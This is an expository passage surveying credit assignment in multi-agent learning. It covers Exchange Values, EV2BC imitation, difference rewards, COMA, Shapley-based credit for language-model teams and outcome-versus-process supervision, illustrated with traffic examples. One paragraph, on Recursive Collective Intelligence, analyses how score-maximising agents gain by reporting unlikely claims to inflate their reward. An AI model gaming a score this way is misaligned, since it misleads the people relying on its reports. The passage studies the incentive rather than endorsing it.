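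Regression also has trouble separating the contributions of people who are rarely apart. *Adjusted Plus-Minus for NHL Players using Ridge Regression* (2012) gives the example of the twins Henrik and Daniel Sedin, who were almost always on the ice together for the Vancouver Canucks. If two players never appear apart, any split of their joint contribution fits the data equally well. Ridge regression, which favours small estimates, gives them equal shares. *Plus-Minus Player Ratings for Soccer* (2017) describes this as intuitively correct for two central defenders who always play together. An equal split is a reasonable default, but the data provide no evidence that the two are equally good.

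### EV-Clustering

Franzmeyer and colleagues reduce the noise by pooling agents who seem to contribute similar amounts. Their method, EV-Clustering, assigns each agent to a cluster and estimates one Exchange Value per cluster, so each estimate draws on more recordings. It chooses the clusters that make the values vary as much as possible across agents. Random clusters would each mix good and bad drivers and have similar values, so maximising the variation favours clusters that separate good drivers from bad ones.

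If a group's score is the sum of its members' contributions, maximising this variance is equivalent to maximising the variance in the clusters' average contributions. The table shows three ways to divide the four drivers into two clusters when their incidents are summed.

| Clusters | Average contributions | Variance across drivers |
|---|---|---|
| A and C; B and D | −0.5 and −1.5 | 0.25 |
| A and B; C and D | 0 and −2 | 1 |
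| A, B and C; D alone | −0.33 and −3 | 1.33 |

The method would group C with A and B, so an engineer who copied the better cluster would also copy C's mistakes. With three clusters, C would be in a cluster of its own.

The researchers tested EV-Clustering on simulated players of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together. Each player had a hidden parameter that ranged from −1 for sabotage to 1 for nearly perfect play. With half the possible pairs observed, clustering reduced the variance of this parameter within clusters by about 89%. The clusters got worse with less data. One likely reason is that the method looks for large differences, and in a small sample many of the largest differences are due to luck.

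The guarantee depends on additivity, the assumption that members' contributions add up. Franzmeyer and colleagues adopt it as an approximation that is common in theoretical work because it gives the simplest non-trivial game. Additivity suits a driver who scrapes parked cars wherever they go, but it suits collisions between moving cars less well, because one driver's mistake often leads to a crash only if the other fails to react. If the only crashes are between C and D, the method would put them in one cluster of bad drivers, although each has a perfect record with everyone else.

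### One-time identifiers

Some datasets give a person a new identifier every time they appear. A roadside camera might number cars as they pass, so a driver who passes every morning looks like a different person each day.

The scores alone then cannot show who contributed what. If the camera records 1,000 scenes with five cars each, the engineer has 1,000 scores but 5,000 unknown contributions. When a scene has two incidents, the engineer can blame one driver for both or split them in any other way, and no other scene will provide evidence against the choice. The only even-handed option is to give all five drivers the same value, but selecting drivers by value would then just select whole scenes.

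Franzmeyer and colleagues add information about behaviour to EV-Clustering. In Overcooked, they recorded how often each player chose each action in the 200 most common situations. They reduced these frequencies to three numbers per player and sorted the players into three clusters. They then ran EV-Clustering starting from these clusters, with a small penalty for moving players away from their behavioural cluster.

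With traffic data, an engineer could measure how each driver brakes and how much room they leave. Tailgaters would form a cluster that appears in hundreds of scenes, even though each driver appears only once. If those scenes had more incidents than the others, tailgaters would get a negative value.

This works only if drivers who behave alike also contribute similarly to the group's score, and if the measurements include the behaviour that matters. The most common situations may not be the most dangerous. Two drivers can follow other cars, brake and merge in the same way on ordinary roads while only one runs red lights.

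In the simulations, clustering greatly reduced the error in the estimated values for anonymised data. Franzmeyer and colleagues caution that behavioural clustering may work less well on real data. They also estimated values for human Overcooked players from anonymised recordings, but could not check those estimates directly because the players' true contributions were unknown.

### Assigning credit during training

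An engineer can replay the scene in a simulator to find out what would have happened if D had braked, but cannot find this out from recordings alone.

The simplest reward for the agents in Wolpert and Tumer's systems is the world utility, which keeps their goals aligned. However, if 100 agents act at once, each one's effect is hard to detect among those of the other 99.

Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, describe a reward with less noise, now usually known as a difference reward:

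D(i) = G(z) − G(z with agent i's action replaced by a default)

G is the world utility and z is the combination of everyone's actions. Agent i cannot affect the subtracted term, so any action that raises D(i) raises G by the same amount. The subtraction also removes much of the noise from the other agents.

Tumer and Wolpert call this the "wonderful life utility". If the default is to do nothing, it is loosely how much G would change if the agent "had never existed", as *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) puts it. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* tested this utility as a reward for agents that each choose a night to visit a bar. Agents that shared the world reward also learned the best solution eventually, but took 5 times as long in one version of the problem and more than 30 times as long in another.

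The choice of default action affects who gets the blame. Suppose D runs a red light and hits C, who had a green light. If the default is to brake, replacing either driver's action prevents the crash, and both get −1. If the default is to follow the signals, C was already doing so and gets 0, while D still gets −1.

Difference rewards can also miss blame that two agents share. If two badly parked cars each block an ambulance, moving only one would not let it through, so both drivers get 0. The Shapley value would give each driver half the blame.

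Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, point out that difference rewards usually need a simulator, and that a suitable default can be hard to choose. Their method, COMA, trains a "critic", a function Q that estimates the future score from the current state s and everyone's actions u. It compares the agent's action with the average of the actions the agent might have taken, while everyone else's actions stay the same:

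A(i) = Q(s, u) − Σ π(u′) × Q(s, u with u′ in place of i's action)

The sum covers agent i's possible actions u′, and π(u′) is the probability that i's policy chooses u′. Suppose a driver approaching a junction brakes 80% of the time and accelerates 20% of the time. If the critic's estimates are −0.1 for braking and −2 for accelerating, the average is −0.48. Subtracting this average gives 0.38 for braking and −1.52 for accelerating, so training makes braking more likely.

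COMA needs neither a default action nor extra simulations, but the credit it assigns is only as accurate as the critic's estimates. It compares an action with the same agent's other actions, whereas the Exchange Value compares one agent with another. If a driver accelerates at every junction, the average over the driver's actions equals the value of accelerating, so the driver gets 0 credit for it. COMA can therefore help a policy improve, but it would be a poor way to choose which human drivers to copy.

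Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Shapley Q-value*, use Shapley's rule in training. An agent's share is what it adds on joining the team, averaged over the orders in which the team could have formed. A team of 20 has 524,288 possible groups without a given agent, so they approximate the average and train a network to estimate directly what an agent adds to a group. They also show that giving every agent the team's full reward is equivalent to splitting it equally, since dividing the reward by a constant does not change which policy is best.

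Their theory assumes that two separate groups never do worse by joining together. This assumption fails for traffic incidents, because C and D have none when apart and six when they meet. *SHAQ* (2021), a later method, makes a similar assumption and considers only the case where all agents form a single group.

### Teams of language models

Developers now build teams of language models in which, for example, one agent plans, others search the web and another checks the answer. The team often gets a single reward for its final answer, and many papers from 2025 and 2026 propose ways to divide that reward among the agents.

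*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains a planner and several workers. Its method is based on the Shapley value, but the full calculation is intractable, so it removes one worker at a time and measures the change in the team's reward. This is in effect a difference reward and has the same weakness as in the ambulance example. If two workers find the same crucial fact, removing either one changes nothing, so neither gets credit. The planner gets credit in proportion to the workers' average credit, counting any harmful worker's credit as zero.

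Removing an agent also changes what the later agents read. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) show that this biases the estimated credit, and that more runs don't reduce the bias. They replace single messages instead of removing whole agents. This is practical in text-based teams because a complete log can contain everything the agents read. A researcher can return to any point in the log, have the same agent write several alternative messages and let the rest of the team continue from each one.

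Chen and colleagues tested this on pairs of agents that solve maths problems, where one writes a plan and the other writes the solution. They ranked alternative messages using four continuations each and compared the result with a ranking from 16 fresh continuations. The rank correlation was 0.69, close to the 0.73 between two separate rankings from 16 continuations. A critic trained on the same runs reached only 0.29, and training it on up to four times as many runs did not close the gap. For teams that exchange short texts, rerunning seems much more reliable than using a critic, though it takes more computation at each decision.

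The method worked less well for larger teams. When the researchers split the continuations in half and compared how each half ranked the opening messages, the correlation was 0.64 for two agents but 0.01 for a chain of ten, mainly because the opening message in that chain had little effect on the final answer. Rerunning also loses its guarantee if the agents depend on something missing from the log, such as a website that has since changed. Recordings of human traffic always leave out a lot, including what the drivers were thinking.

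*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) avoids extra reward evaluations by using ridge regression to fit an additive model to a batch of runs, much as sports analysts do for line-ups. When agents act in a fixed order, it divides the credit into a direct effect and an indirect effect through later agents. A planner whose own text adds little can therefore still get credit for prompting a better solution.

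An additive model misses cases in which the reward depends on a combination of actions, so Deshmukh and colleagues also tried adding a term for each pair. If only C and D clash, a term for that pair would fit the scores of the four drivers perfectly, but it would still not show which of the two to blame. With 120 drivers, the model would need 7,140 such terms.

In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) use a language model to trace each part of the final answer back to the agents that introduced or developed it. A version of Shapley's rule then divides the credit, without any reruns. For a team of three agents that answered medical questions, this method needed 85.7% fewer model calls than calculating the Shapley values in full, and the two methods' rankings of the agents largely agreed. But the method relies on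 a language model to judge individual steps. Jiang and colleagues also found cases in which an agent contributed little to the answer but could do a lot of damage if it failed.

Blame may be harder to assign than credit. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses Shapley values only when the team succeeds. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for finding the cause of a failure, assigns blame by convention. If one agent invents a fact and a checker fails to catch it, the blame goes to the checker, because the team could still have recovered until then. By the same convention, a driver whose job was to watch for people running red lights would be blamed for failing to avoid one. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure can have several plausible explanations and no single root cause. This seems right for C and D, since the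 crashes would stop if either changed.

Even a perfect division of a group's score keeps the score's faults. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai et al., 2026) analyses teams that combine their members' findings into one list and use Shapley values to divide the score. If the score is the share of all true findings that the team reports, any claim that might be true raises the expected score, so agents do best by reporting everything they can think of. The F1 score also penalises false claims, so a new claim raises the expected score only if its probability of being true is more than half the current score. With an F1 of 0.6, agents still gain by reporting claims that they think are only 31% likely to be true.

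## Does imitating the agents with good scores produce better agents?

Once each driver in a set of recordings has an Exchange Value, an engineer can train a car to copy only the best drivers. Franzmeyer and colleagues call this method EV2BC, for Exchange Value based behaviour cloning. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy the actions recorded in demonstrations. EV2BC applies it only to agents whose Exchange Value is above a threshold c. Training minimises:

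L(θ) = −Σ log π(a | s), summed over the recorded states s and actions a of every agent i with EV(i) > c

Here θ stands for the adjustable parameters of the policy π. Suppose a selected driver brakes at a junction. If the policy gives braking a probability of 20% in that state, this example adds 1.61 to the loss. At 80%, it adds 0.22, so training to reduce the loss makes braking more likely. Drivers below the threshold add nothing to the loss, so the policy neither copies them nor learns to avoid their mistakes.

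### Choosing the threshold

A higher threshold gives the policy better drivers to copy but less data to learn from. Franzmeyer and colleagues set it at the 90th, 67th or 50th percentile of Exchange Values, depending on the environment, so they copied between a tenth and half of the agents. A percentile threshold selects some drivers even if every driver in the recordings is reckless.

Less data usually covers fewer situations. If none of the best tenth of drivers drove in snow, the car has no example of it to learn from. A strict threshold also favours lucky drivers, because Exchange Values are estimates. A careless driver who appears in only two recordings, both without incidents, can easily outrank a careful driver with a hundred.

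Bui and colleagues tested a similar trade-off in *MisoDICE*, which selects whole team trajectories instead of individual agents. They mixed 200 expert trajectories from the video game StarCraft II with 1,000 poor ones, then varied the number their method treated as expert from 50 to 1,200. The trained teams generally did best with about 200 and worse with 50 or with 800 or more, although the differences were modest. The best setting matched the true number of expert trajectories, which an engineer with real recordings would not know.

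### Selecting drivers or selecting scenes

A simpler method is to keep the recordings with the best group scores and copy every driver in them. It doesn't require Exchange Values, but it copies any bad drivers in those recordings and discards the good drivers in the rest.

Suppose half of all drivers are careful and never cause an incident, while each careless driver causes an incident in half of their recordings. Each recording has five randomly chosen drivers. The table compares three ways to choose whom to copy, assuming the engineer has enough data to identify the careful drivers exactly.

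| Whom the car copies | Share of the data kept | Careless drivers' share of what is kept |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 50% |
| Everyone in recordings without incidents | 24% | 33% |
| Drivers with high Exchange Values | 50% | 0% |

A careful driver's recording is free of incidents only if the other four drivers cause none, which happens 32% of the time. Group selection therefore discards about two thirds of the careful driving and still leaves one careless driver for every two careful ones. The advantage of selecting individuals would shrink if the Exchange Values were noisier.

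### Results in three simulated environments

Franzmeyer and colleagues compared EV2BC with group selection and with plain cloning, which copies everyone. Their StarCraft scenario, 2s3z, is a battle between two teams of five units, with a separate agent controlling each unit on one side. For the shared resource pool, the score in the table is the pool's final size. The results for the cooking game Overcooked come from recordings of human players in two kitchens.

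| Test | EV2BC | Group selection | Plain cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 2s3z | 17.38 | 15.41 | 12.14 |
| Shared pool, 12 agents | 10,577 | 5,324 | 2,694 |
| Overcooked, one kitchen | 170.9 | 163.3 | 153.3 |
| Overcooked, the other kitchen | 114.9 | 102.2 | 104.9 |

EV2BC did best in all four tests, but the StarCraft result does not cleanly compare individual and group selection. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers also restricted EV2BC's data to high-scoring trajectories in that game, so EV2BC benefited from both kinds of selection. Group selection alone improved on plain cloning by 3.27 points, compared with 5.24 for EV2BC.

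The difference was largest in the shared pool, where EV2BC left almost twice as much as group selection and four times as much as plain cloning. Compound growth exaggerates the difference in behaviour. If the pool started at 200 units and ran for 50 steps, its average net growth per step was 8.3% with EV2BC, 6.8% with group selection and 5.3% with plain cloning. A group that took nothing would have ended with about 14 million units. EV2BC left far less, which suggests that copying real consumption kept the policy away from the extreme behaviour that would have maximised the score.

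The Overcooked gains were smaller, about 11% and 10% over plain cloning. They are still encouraging, because selecting players by estimated Exchange Value would probably not have helped in both kitchens if the estimates had been mostly noise. Group selection did slightly worse than plain cloning in one kitchen, so the harm from discarding data by group score can outweigh the benefit.

EV2BC's lead also had an exception in Overcooked's Coordination Ring kitchen. When the data included adversarial players, who sabotage the cooking, group selection scored 14.6 and EV2BC scored 12.4. Both scores are far below those from human data, so neither method produced an agent that cooked competently.

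Team size is one possible reason. In a kitchen with two cooks, a saboteur can ruin the whole game, so a good team score is strong evidence about both players, whereas one greedy member in a group of 12 is easier to miss. This would also fit EV2BC's large advantage in the shared pool, but the environments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Do the trained agents have the trait?

Franzmeyer and colleagues judged the trained policies by the same Desired Value Function that they had used to select the demonstrators. This did not guarantee a higher score, because the policies had to act in the environment and could have failed there. The results show that EV2BC raises the score, but not that the policies acquired the trait it stands in for, such as restraint or cooperativeness.

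The researchers could easily have designed a stronger test for the shared pool. They had scores for both the final pool and the worst-off member, so they could have selected agents by the first score and then checked the second under the trained policy. If both improved, the policy would have learned something broader than how to leave resources untouched.

The evidence about the demonstrators is better, since EV-Clustering separated helpful players from destructive ones quite well in the Overcooked simulations. But a policy can copy a helpful player badly, or copy habits that only work with certain partners, so the trained policy needs to be tested separately.

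The difference between scoring well and behaving as desired matters less in games than in driving. The score in Overcooked measures soup, which is mostly what someone training an agent for the game wants. A low incident count is only part of what someone wants when training a car to drive carefully. However, Franzmeyer and colleagues did not test EV2BC on recorded traffic, their leading example, and left real-world domains to future work.

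### Learning from the agents who were not selected

EV2BC ignores everyone below its threshold. Later work suggests that this wastes useful data.

Bui and colleagues use a language model to compare pairs of unlabelled team trajectories, based on details such as the units' health and positions. A second model learns from these comparisons to estimate a reward for every step, then ranks the trajectories by total reward. The top-ranked trajectories become the expert set. Their imitation algorithm, MisoDICE, then clones from all the data but gives more weight to actions that resemble the expert set.

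They also ran ordinary cloning with three different weightings on 19 StarCraft tasks. The table gives the average scores for one battle between two teams of five.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Clone all the data | 9.2 |
| Clone only the expert set | 10.2 |
| Clone both with equal weight | 11.7 |
| MisoDICE | 12.4 |

Cloning only the expert set beat cloning everything on 16 of the 19 tasks, but often by a small margin. Giving the two sets equal weight also beat using the expert set alone on 16 tasks. MisoDICE had or tied for the highest score on all 19. EV2BC might therefore do better if it gave drivers with low Exchange Values less weight instead of none.

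These results also come closer to an independent test, because the language model compared trajectories without access to the game's score, which the researchers used to judge the trained teams. The model's comparisons and the score are still closely related, since a team with healthier units is usually winning.

However, the data suited group selection unusually well because the researchers sampled each trajectory from either an expert or a poor set. Teams that mix good and bad members are harder to learn from. Kou, Li and colleagues built such teams in *Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Agent-aware Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). In one of their StarCraft datasets, between one and three of the five units followed a mediocre policy and the rest followed a poor one.

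The method learns from pairs of game segments. For 500 pairs, a scripted teacher labels which team did better and in which segment each unit had the better policy. A network learns to predict these labels and then estimates which units are good in 3,000 further pairs. Training moves the policy towards the better segment and away from the worse one.

Learning to avoid everything a losing team did would also mean learning to avoid what its good members did, so Kou and colleagues give the team's worst members the most weight. When they gave the most weight to its best members instead, scores fell on all four datasets they tried, in one case from 11.3 to 7.86. In driving, giving the worst members the most weight would mean learning to avoid what the driver who ran the red light did, but not the good driving of others in the scene.

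The method beat plain cloning on all 24 datasets and had the best score on 15. On the others, at least one rival did better, sometimes one with access to the true rewards. These results show how useful individual credit can be when it is accurate. The scripted teacher knew which policy controlled each unit, but an engineer with traffic recordings would have to estimate each driver's contribution from the incident counts.

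### Selecting moments instead of people

Selecting whole drivers can also be too coarse, because EV2BC copies all of a selected driver's habits, good and bad. *SynIL* (2026) makes the same objection to filtering whole trajectories, which also removes the good parts of bad trajectories.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) is based on the observation that demonstrators are often better in some contexts than in others. Its method estimates each demonstrator's expertise and the quality of their data, then trains a policy that can also practise in the environment. According to the paper, little can be learned if all the demonstrators are poor. Practice gives the policy another source of information, but a driving policy would need a simulator or a safe place to practise.

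Some methods also need to know which agent produced each trajectory. In *Learning Strategy Representation for Imitation Learning in Multi-Agent Games*, Lei, Lee and colleagues instead learn a numerical description of the strategy in each player's trajectory. This resembles the behavioural clusters that Franzmeyer and colleagues use when drivers have one-time identifiers.

Work on robots supports selecting which demonstrations to imitate when judgements of individual demonstrations are available. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) cites an experiment called RoboMimic, in which removing the worst demonstrations from a dataset produced by several people significantly improved the trained policies. The paper also cites evidence that choosing varied demonstrations without regard to quality does not always help.

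### Tests on real traffic

The closest test of this question on real traffic data selects drivers by how much they turn. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak, 2025) uses nuPlan, a dataset of 1,282 hours of driving from four cities. A policy normally learns from the car that made the recording, but there is little to learn from a car that spends the whole scene at a red light. The paper therefore adds the paths of other vehicles that the recording car's sensors detected.

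Each vehicle's total turning, h, was the sum of its changes of heading in radians. Its chance of selection was proportional to exp(h/τ). With τ at 0.5, a vehicle that made a 90-degree turn was about 23 times as likely to be selected as one that drove straight. With τ at infinity, every vehicle had the same chance.

The researchers tested the policies in difficult simulated scenes, where the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements without reacting. The table shows scores out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, for policies trained with up to one extra vehicle per scene.

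| Training scenes | No extra vehicles | Selected for turning | Selected at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 83.0 | 82.8 | 76.3 |
| 10,000 | 83.9 | 91.3 | 92.5 |
| 100,000 | 91.2 | 93.8 | 92.5 |

The researchers did not use collisions to select the vehicles, so collisions are an independent outcome. But the result is weak evidence about whether selecting good drivers works. With 10,000 scenes, vehicles chosen at random helped as much as those chosen for turning, so the benefit probably came from having more data. With 1,000 scenes, random vehicles made the policy worse. A test of EV2BC on traffic would need the same kind of control, a policy trained on an equal number of randomly chosen drivers.

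Sonmez and colleagues acknowledge that some of the vehicles they copied may have been driving unsafely. They suggest that future work could classify drivers and filter out the unsafe ones, which is what EV2BC is meant to do.

Tesla has selected examples of human driving to imitate on a much larger scale, but without using incident counts. Greenspun (2023) quotes a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk in which a Tesla employee says the company used data from human drivers only "when they handled a situation well". Human labellers graded the videos, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". Grading individual videos avoids having to divide a group score or assume that a good driver always drives well, but it means people must again judge behaviour directly.

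Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety dashboard prepared for European regulators, describes the resulting network as imitating "high quality and safe driving from humans". It reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road, than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. These real-road figures don't measure how much the selection of videos contributed, because the comparison is with human driving and not with a network trained on ungraded videos. Drivers also choose when to switch the system on and must supervise it, so they may prevent some of its collisions. Tesla acknowledges that its comparison does not control for weather, time of day or traffic density, and should not be read as a causal estimate.

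Copying people would still be a problem even if the selection were perfect. A careful driver may slow down because she has seen a child behind a parked van. If the car's sensors miss the child, nothing in the policy's input explains why she slowed down, so the policy cannot learn when to slow down. *IGDrivSim* (2024) calls this an imitation gap. In its experiments, based on real driving data from Waymo, policies that observed less than the human drivers struggled to learn good behaviour from demonstrations alone. The paper argues that imitation then needs a supplement such as reinforcement learning, which would bring back the problem of writing a reward.

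### An independent judge for conversation

EV2BC has not been tested on conversations either, but a related experiment shows why the choice of judge matters. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) trained a language model to pursue social goals in conversation, such as reaching an agreement. The model first copied a stronger model's conversations, then learned from those of its own conversations that GPT-4, another language model, had rated highly. As in EV2BC, a score determined which behaviour the policy copied, although GPT-4 rated the speakers directly.

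The researchers then had both GPT-4 and people rate the trained models on difficult tasks. Both sets of ratings showed that learning from highly rated conversations made the models better at achieving their goals. However, GPT-4 significantly overestimated the trained models' abilities relative to the human ratings, and the gap grew as training went on. With GPT-4's ratings alone, the improvement would have looked larger than it was.

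## What does a learner lose when it sees only the total?

EV2BC copies everything a selected driver did. The incident counts behind the selection are evidence of who drove well, but not of which actions prevented incidents. To identify those actions, a training method has to divide the total among the steps of a trajectory, much as the Exchange Value divides it among agents.

With process supervision, every step has its own reward, so the learner doesn't have to work out which steps deserve credit. With outcome supervision, it has only the states, the actions and a single number R for the whole trajectory. The difference is like that between a teacher who marks every line of a maths solution and one who marks only the answer. Marking every line shows where a mistake occurred and catches solutions that reach the right answer by a wrong route. It also takes much more human effort, though AI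 developers have done it on a large scale.

### Recovering the steps from the totals

A learner can't tell from one total how much each step contributed, but it can work out what each kind of step is worth by comparing many totals. Suppose a driving instructor deducts points for following too closely and for rolling through stop signs, but announces only the total. A learner who follows too closely three times and rolls through one stop sign loses 9 points. On the next drive, the learner follows too closely once, rolls through two stop signs and loses 8. The only penalties that fit both drives are 2 points for following too closely and 3 for rolling through a stop sign.

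This works only if the drives differ. If the learner always followed too closely twice for each stop sign, penalties of 3 for following too closely and 1 for the stop sign would fit the totals just as well as 2 and 3.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, do the same with regression. From a set of candidate reward functions, they choose the r that minimises:

Σ [r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − R]²

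The outer sum covers the recorded trajectories, and H is the number of steps in each. The method fits r on half of the data and uses it to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half. It then passes the result to any offline learning algorithm, which learns only from a fixed set of recordings.

### Coverage

The fitted rewards match the recorded drives, but the engineer needs them to be right for a new policy that drives differently. Their accuracy there depends on coverage, which is how well the recordings represent what the new policy would do.

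Step coverage compares how often the new policy would take each action in a given situation with how often the recorded drivers took it there. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio of the first frequency to the second. Trajectory coverage makes the same comparison for whole trajectories. A low ratio is good in both cases.

Suppose the recorded drivers toss a coin at each of 20 forks, and the new policy always turns the correct way. Each correct turn appears in half of the recordings, so C is 2. The complete correct route appears in only one of 2²⁰ recordings, so the ratio for trajectories is 2²⁰, or over a million.

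Conventional wisdom held that outcome supervision needs trajectory coverage, which is rarely available. Jia and colleagues prove that step coverage is enough. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error in the estimated value of a new policy is at most of the order of:

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(N/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of trajectories, N is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The error grows with the length of the trajectory, but not exponentially.

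Errors in the step rewards might cancel out in the recordings and then add up under the new policy. Suppose the fitted reward is too high by e for one direction at each of the 20 forks and too low by e for the other. In the coin-toss recordings, the errors partly cancel, and the average squared error in the total is 20e². A policy that always takes the overrated direction has a total error of 20e, or 400e² when squared. That is 20 times as large, whereas the ratio for trajectories would allow a factor of a million. An error that could badly mislead the new policy would therefore also show up in the recorded totals.

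Jia and colleagues conclude that if outcome supervision does worse than process supervision in practice, the cause is probably the algorithms rather than a lack of information. Their conclusion assumes that the set of candidate reward functions contains the true one, and that the outcome is the sum of the rewards for each step.

### Step rewards from reruns

A designer who can rerun a trajectory from any point can also use those reruns to get step rewards. Jia and colleagues show that the designer should reward each action with its advantage, which is the expected outcome after the action minus the expected outcome before it, if a reference policy makes all the other choices. They show that using only the expected outcome after the action can produce a worse policy.

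Suppose a driver can take a main road or a back road. On the main road, 80% of trips arrive on time whichever lane she picks. The back road forks, and one branch always gets her there on time while the other never does. The reference policy makes each choice at random, so 65% of its trips arrive on time.

| Route | Arrives on time | Expected outcomes added up | Advantages added up |
|---|---|---|---|
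| Main road, either lane | 80% | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.15 + 0 = 0.15 |
| Back road, good branch | 100% | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | −0.15 + 0.5 = 0.35 |

Rewarding expected outcomes favours the main road because the driver gets credit twice for being in a good position. The advantages add up to the route's true improvement over the reference policy, so they favour the back road. Decroos and colleagues use a similar principle to value football actions, measuring how each one changes the chance of a goal.

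### Exploring with only the total

An online learner chooses what to try next, so poor feedback also affects the data it collects. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for which the number of episodes needed grows as H³, where H is the number of steps in an episode, provided that a single dataset could in principle cover every policy under consideration. That is at most about H times as many episodes as a comparable method needs when it sees the reward for each step.

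An agent that fits a reward function first and then explores with it may get stuck where nothing it observes would correct its mistaken rewards. In the worst case, no number of episodes is enough. Chen and colleagues therefore estimate the rewards and the value of future behaviour together.

They also construct problems in which outcome supervision is exponentially harder than learning from step rewards. The problems have only two steps, and the agent already knows how its actions change the situation. If the reward depends on d features, the number of episodes needed grows as d² with step rewards, but as e^(cd) for some constant c with only the total.

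Learning from the total can therefore be hard even when trajectories are short. Chen and colleagues prove this by showing that the problem is as hard as a known one in which nearly every choice gets the same score, so trial and error gives almost no hint of where the good choices are. Separate rewards for each step would have provided that hint. An engineer who trains a car in a simulator has to explore by trial and error, unlike one who works from a fixed set of traffic recordings.

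### Sums and all-or-nothing outcomes

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more exactly how much extra data outcome supervision requires in offline learning. To get within ε of the best average total, a learner needs on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories with outcome supervision, compared with H³/ε² with process supervision. Doubling the length of the trajectories therefore multiplies the number needed by 16 with outcome supervision and by 8 with process supervision. These exponents are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Ren and Xie let each step reward range from 0 to 1, so a total can be as high as H.

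The proof uses a chain of two-way choices in which one option is always slightly better. The label is very noisy because it is always either 0 or H and matches the true total only on average, as if a judge could award only 0 or 20 points out of 20. The extra factor of H is therefore a worst case, and a learner with exact totals could do much better.

The result is very different for an all-or-nothing outcome, which is 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a task has 20 two-way choices that must all be right, and the recordings come from random behaviour. The table shows how many recordings a learner needs with different kinds of feedback.

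| Feedback on each recording | Recordings needed |
|---|---|
| A mark for every choice | 1 |
| The exact number of wrong choices | 20, if they vary enough |
| Whether all 20 choices were right | More than 262,144 |

In the first row, a choice marked wrong reveals the right one, since there are only two options. In the second, each count gives one equation for 20 unknowns. The third row comes from Ren and Xie, who prove that the expected shortfall in the success rate can be at least:

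¼ × (1 − n / 2^(H−1))

With 262,144 recordings, this is still one eighth. Random behaviour gets all 20 choices right about once in a million trajectories, and a failure does not show whether one choice was wrong or all of them. Step coverage is as good as in the forks example (C is 2 in both), so good step coverage is not enough when the outcome is not a sum.

### Do traffic recordings resemble the hard case?

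An incident count is a sum, while "no incident" is an all-or-nothing label. Traffic recordings almost never contain a failure, so an engineer who has only the label is not in the hard case behind the exponential problem, where almost every recorded trajectory fails.

Part of the result still applies, because each label provides very little information when nearly all labels are the same, whether most indicate failure or success. Incident counts are also noisy in much the way the 0-or-20 judge is, because a reckless drive usually ends without an incident. A crash report normally gives the time of the crash, which narrows the search for the cause, but the decisive mistake may have come several seconds earlier.

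The exponential growth does not occur when failures are rare, because an all-or-nothing label then behaves almost like a sum. If each of 20 steps carries an independent 0.1% risk of an incident, the risks add up to 2%, and the chance of at least one incident is 1.98%. The engineer therefore loses almost no information by recording whether any incident occurred instead of how many.

Suppose a choice at a junction raises the risk of an incident on a drive from 1 to 2 in 10,000, and half of drivers make that choice. The engineer would need about 470,000 drives for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the drives were twice as long and had twice the background risk, the engineer would need about 785,000. In the hard case, increasing the number of choices from 20 to 40 raises the threshold from 262,144 recordings to about 275 billion.

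The starting point is also much better than in the hard case. A policy that copies everyone in the traffic recordings will probably complete most drives without an incident, while one that copies the hard case's random behaviour will succeed once in a million attempts.

Ren and Xie's general analysis supports this distinction. They use two coefficients to measure how much information an outcome hides. For all-or-nothing outcomes, one of these is at most 1/v², where v is the lowest chance of completing the remaining steps without a failure. If v is 98%, the coefficient is at most 1.04. However, v is the lowest chance across every policy under consideration, including bad ones. A car that starts training from random behaviour in a simulator and crashes on nearly every drive is much closer to the hard case than one that starts from human recordings.

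### Scoring a drive in parts

Splitting a trajectory into segments gives a learner more labels. Du and colleagues, who suggested rating each part of a drive separately, found that the benefit depends on the kind of label. More segments can speed up learning enormously when annotators give each one only a thumbs up or down, but hardly help when annotators report a numerical total for each.

In their model, an annotator gives a segment with total reward x a thumbs up with probability:

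1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This probability rises from 50% to 73% as x goes from 0 to 1, but only from 99.3% to 99.8% as x goes from 5 to 6, so the labels barely distinguish a good drive from a slightly better one. Shorter segments have totals closer to zero, where the labels vary more.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extend these results to problems with very many possible situations. For thumbs up or down, they prove that the worst-case regret, the total reward lost while learning, is at least proportional to:

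e^(B/2m) × √m

B is the largest total a trajectory can have and m is the number of segments. With B at 10, the expression changes as follows:

| Segments | Value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 148 |
| 2 | 17 |
| 5 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 5.7 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few cuts. Liu and colleagues also let the learner choose where to cut, and found that equal segments gave the best guarantee. The theory does not consider how easily people can judge a drive, and cutting it at junctions may still help with that.

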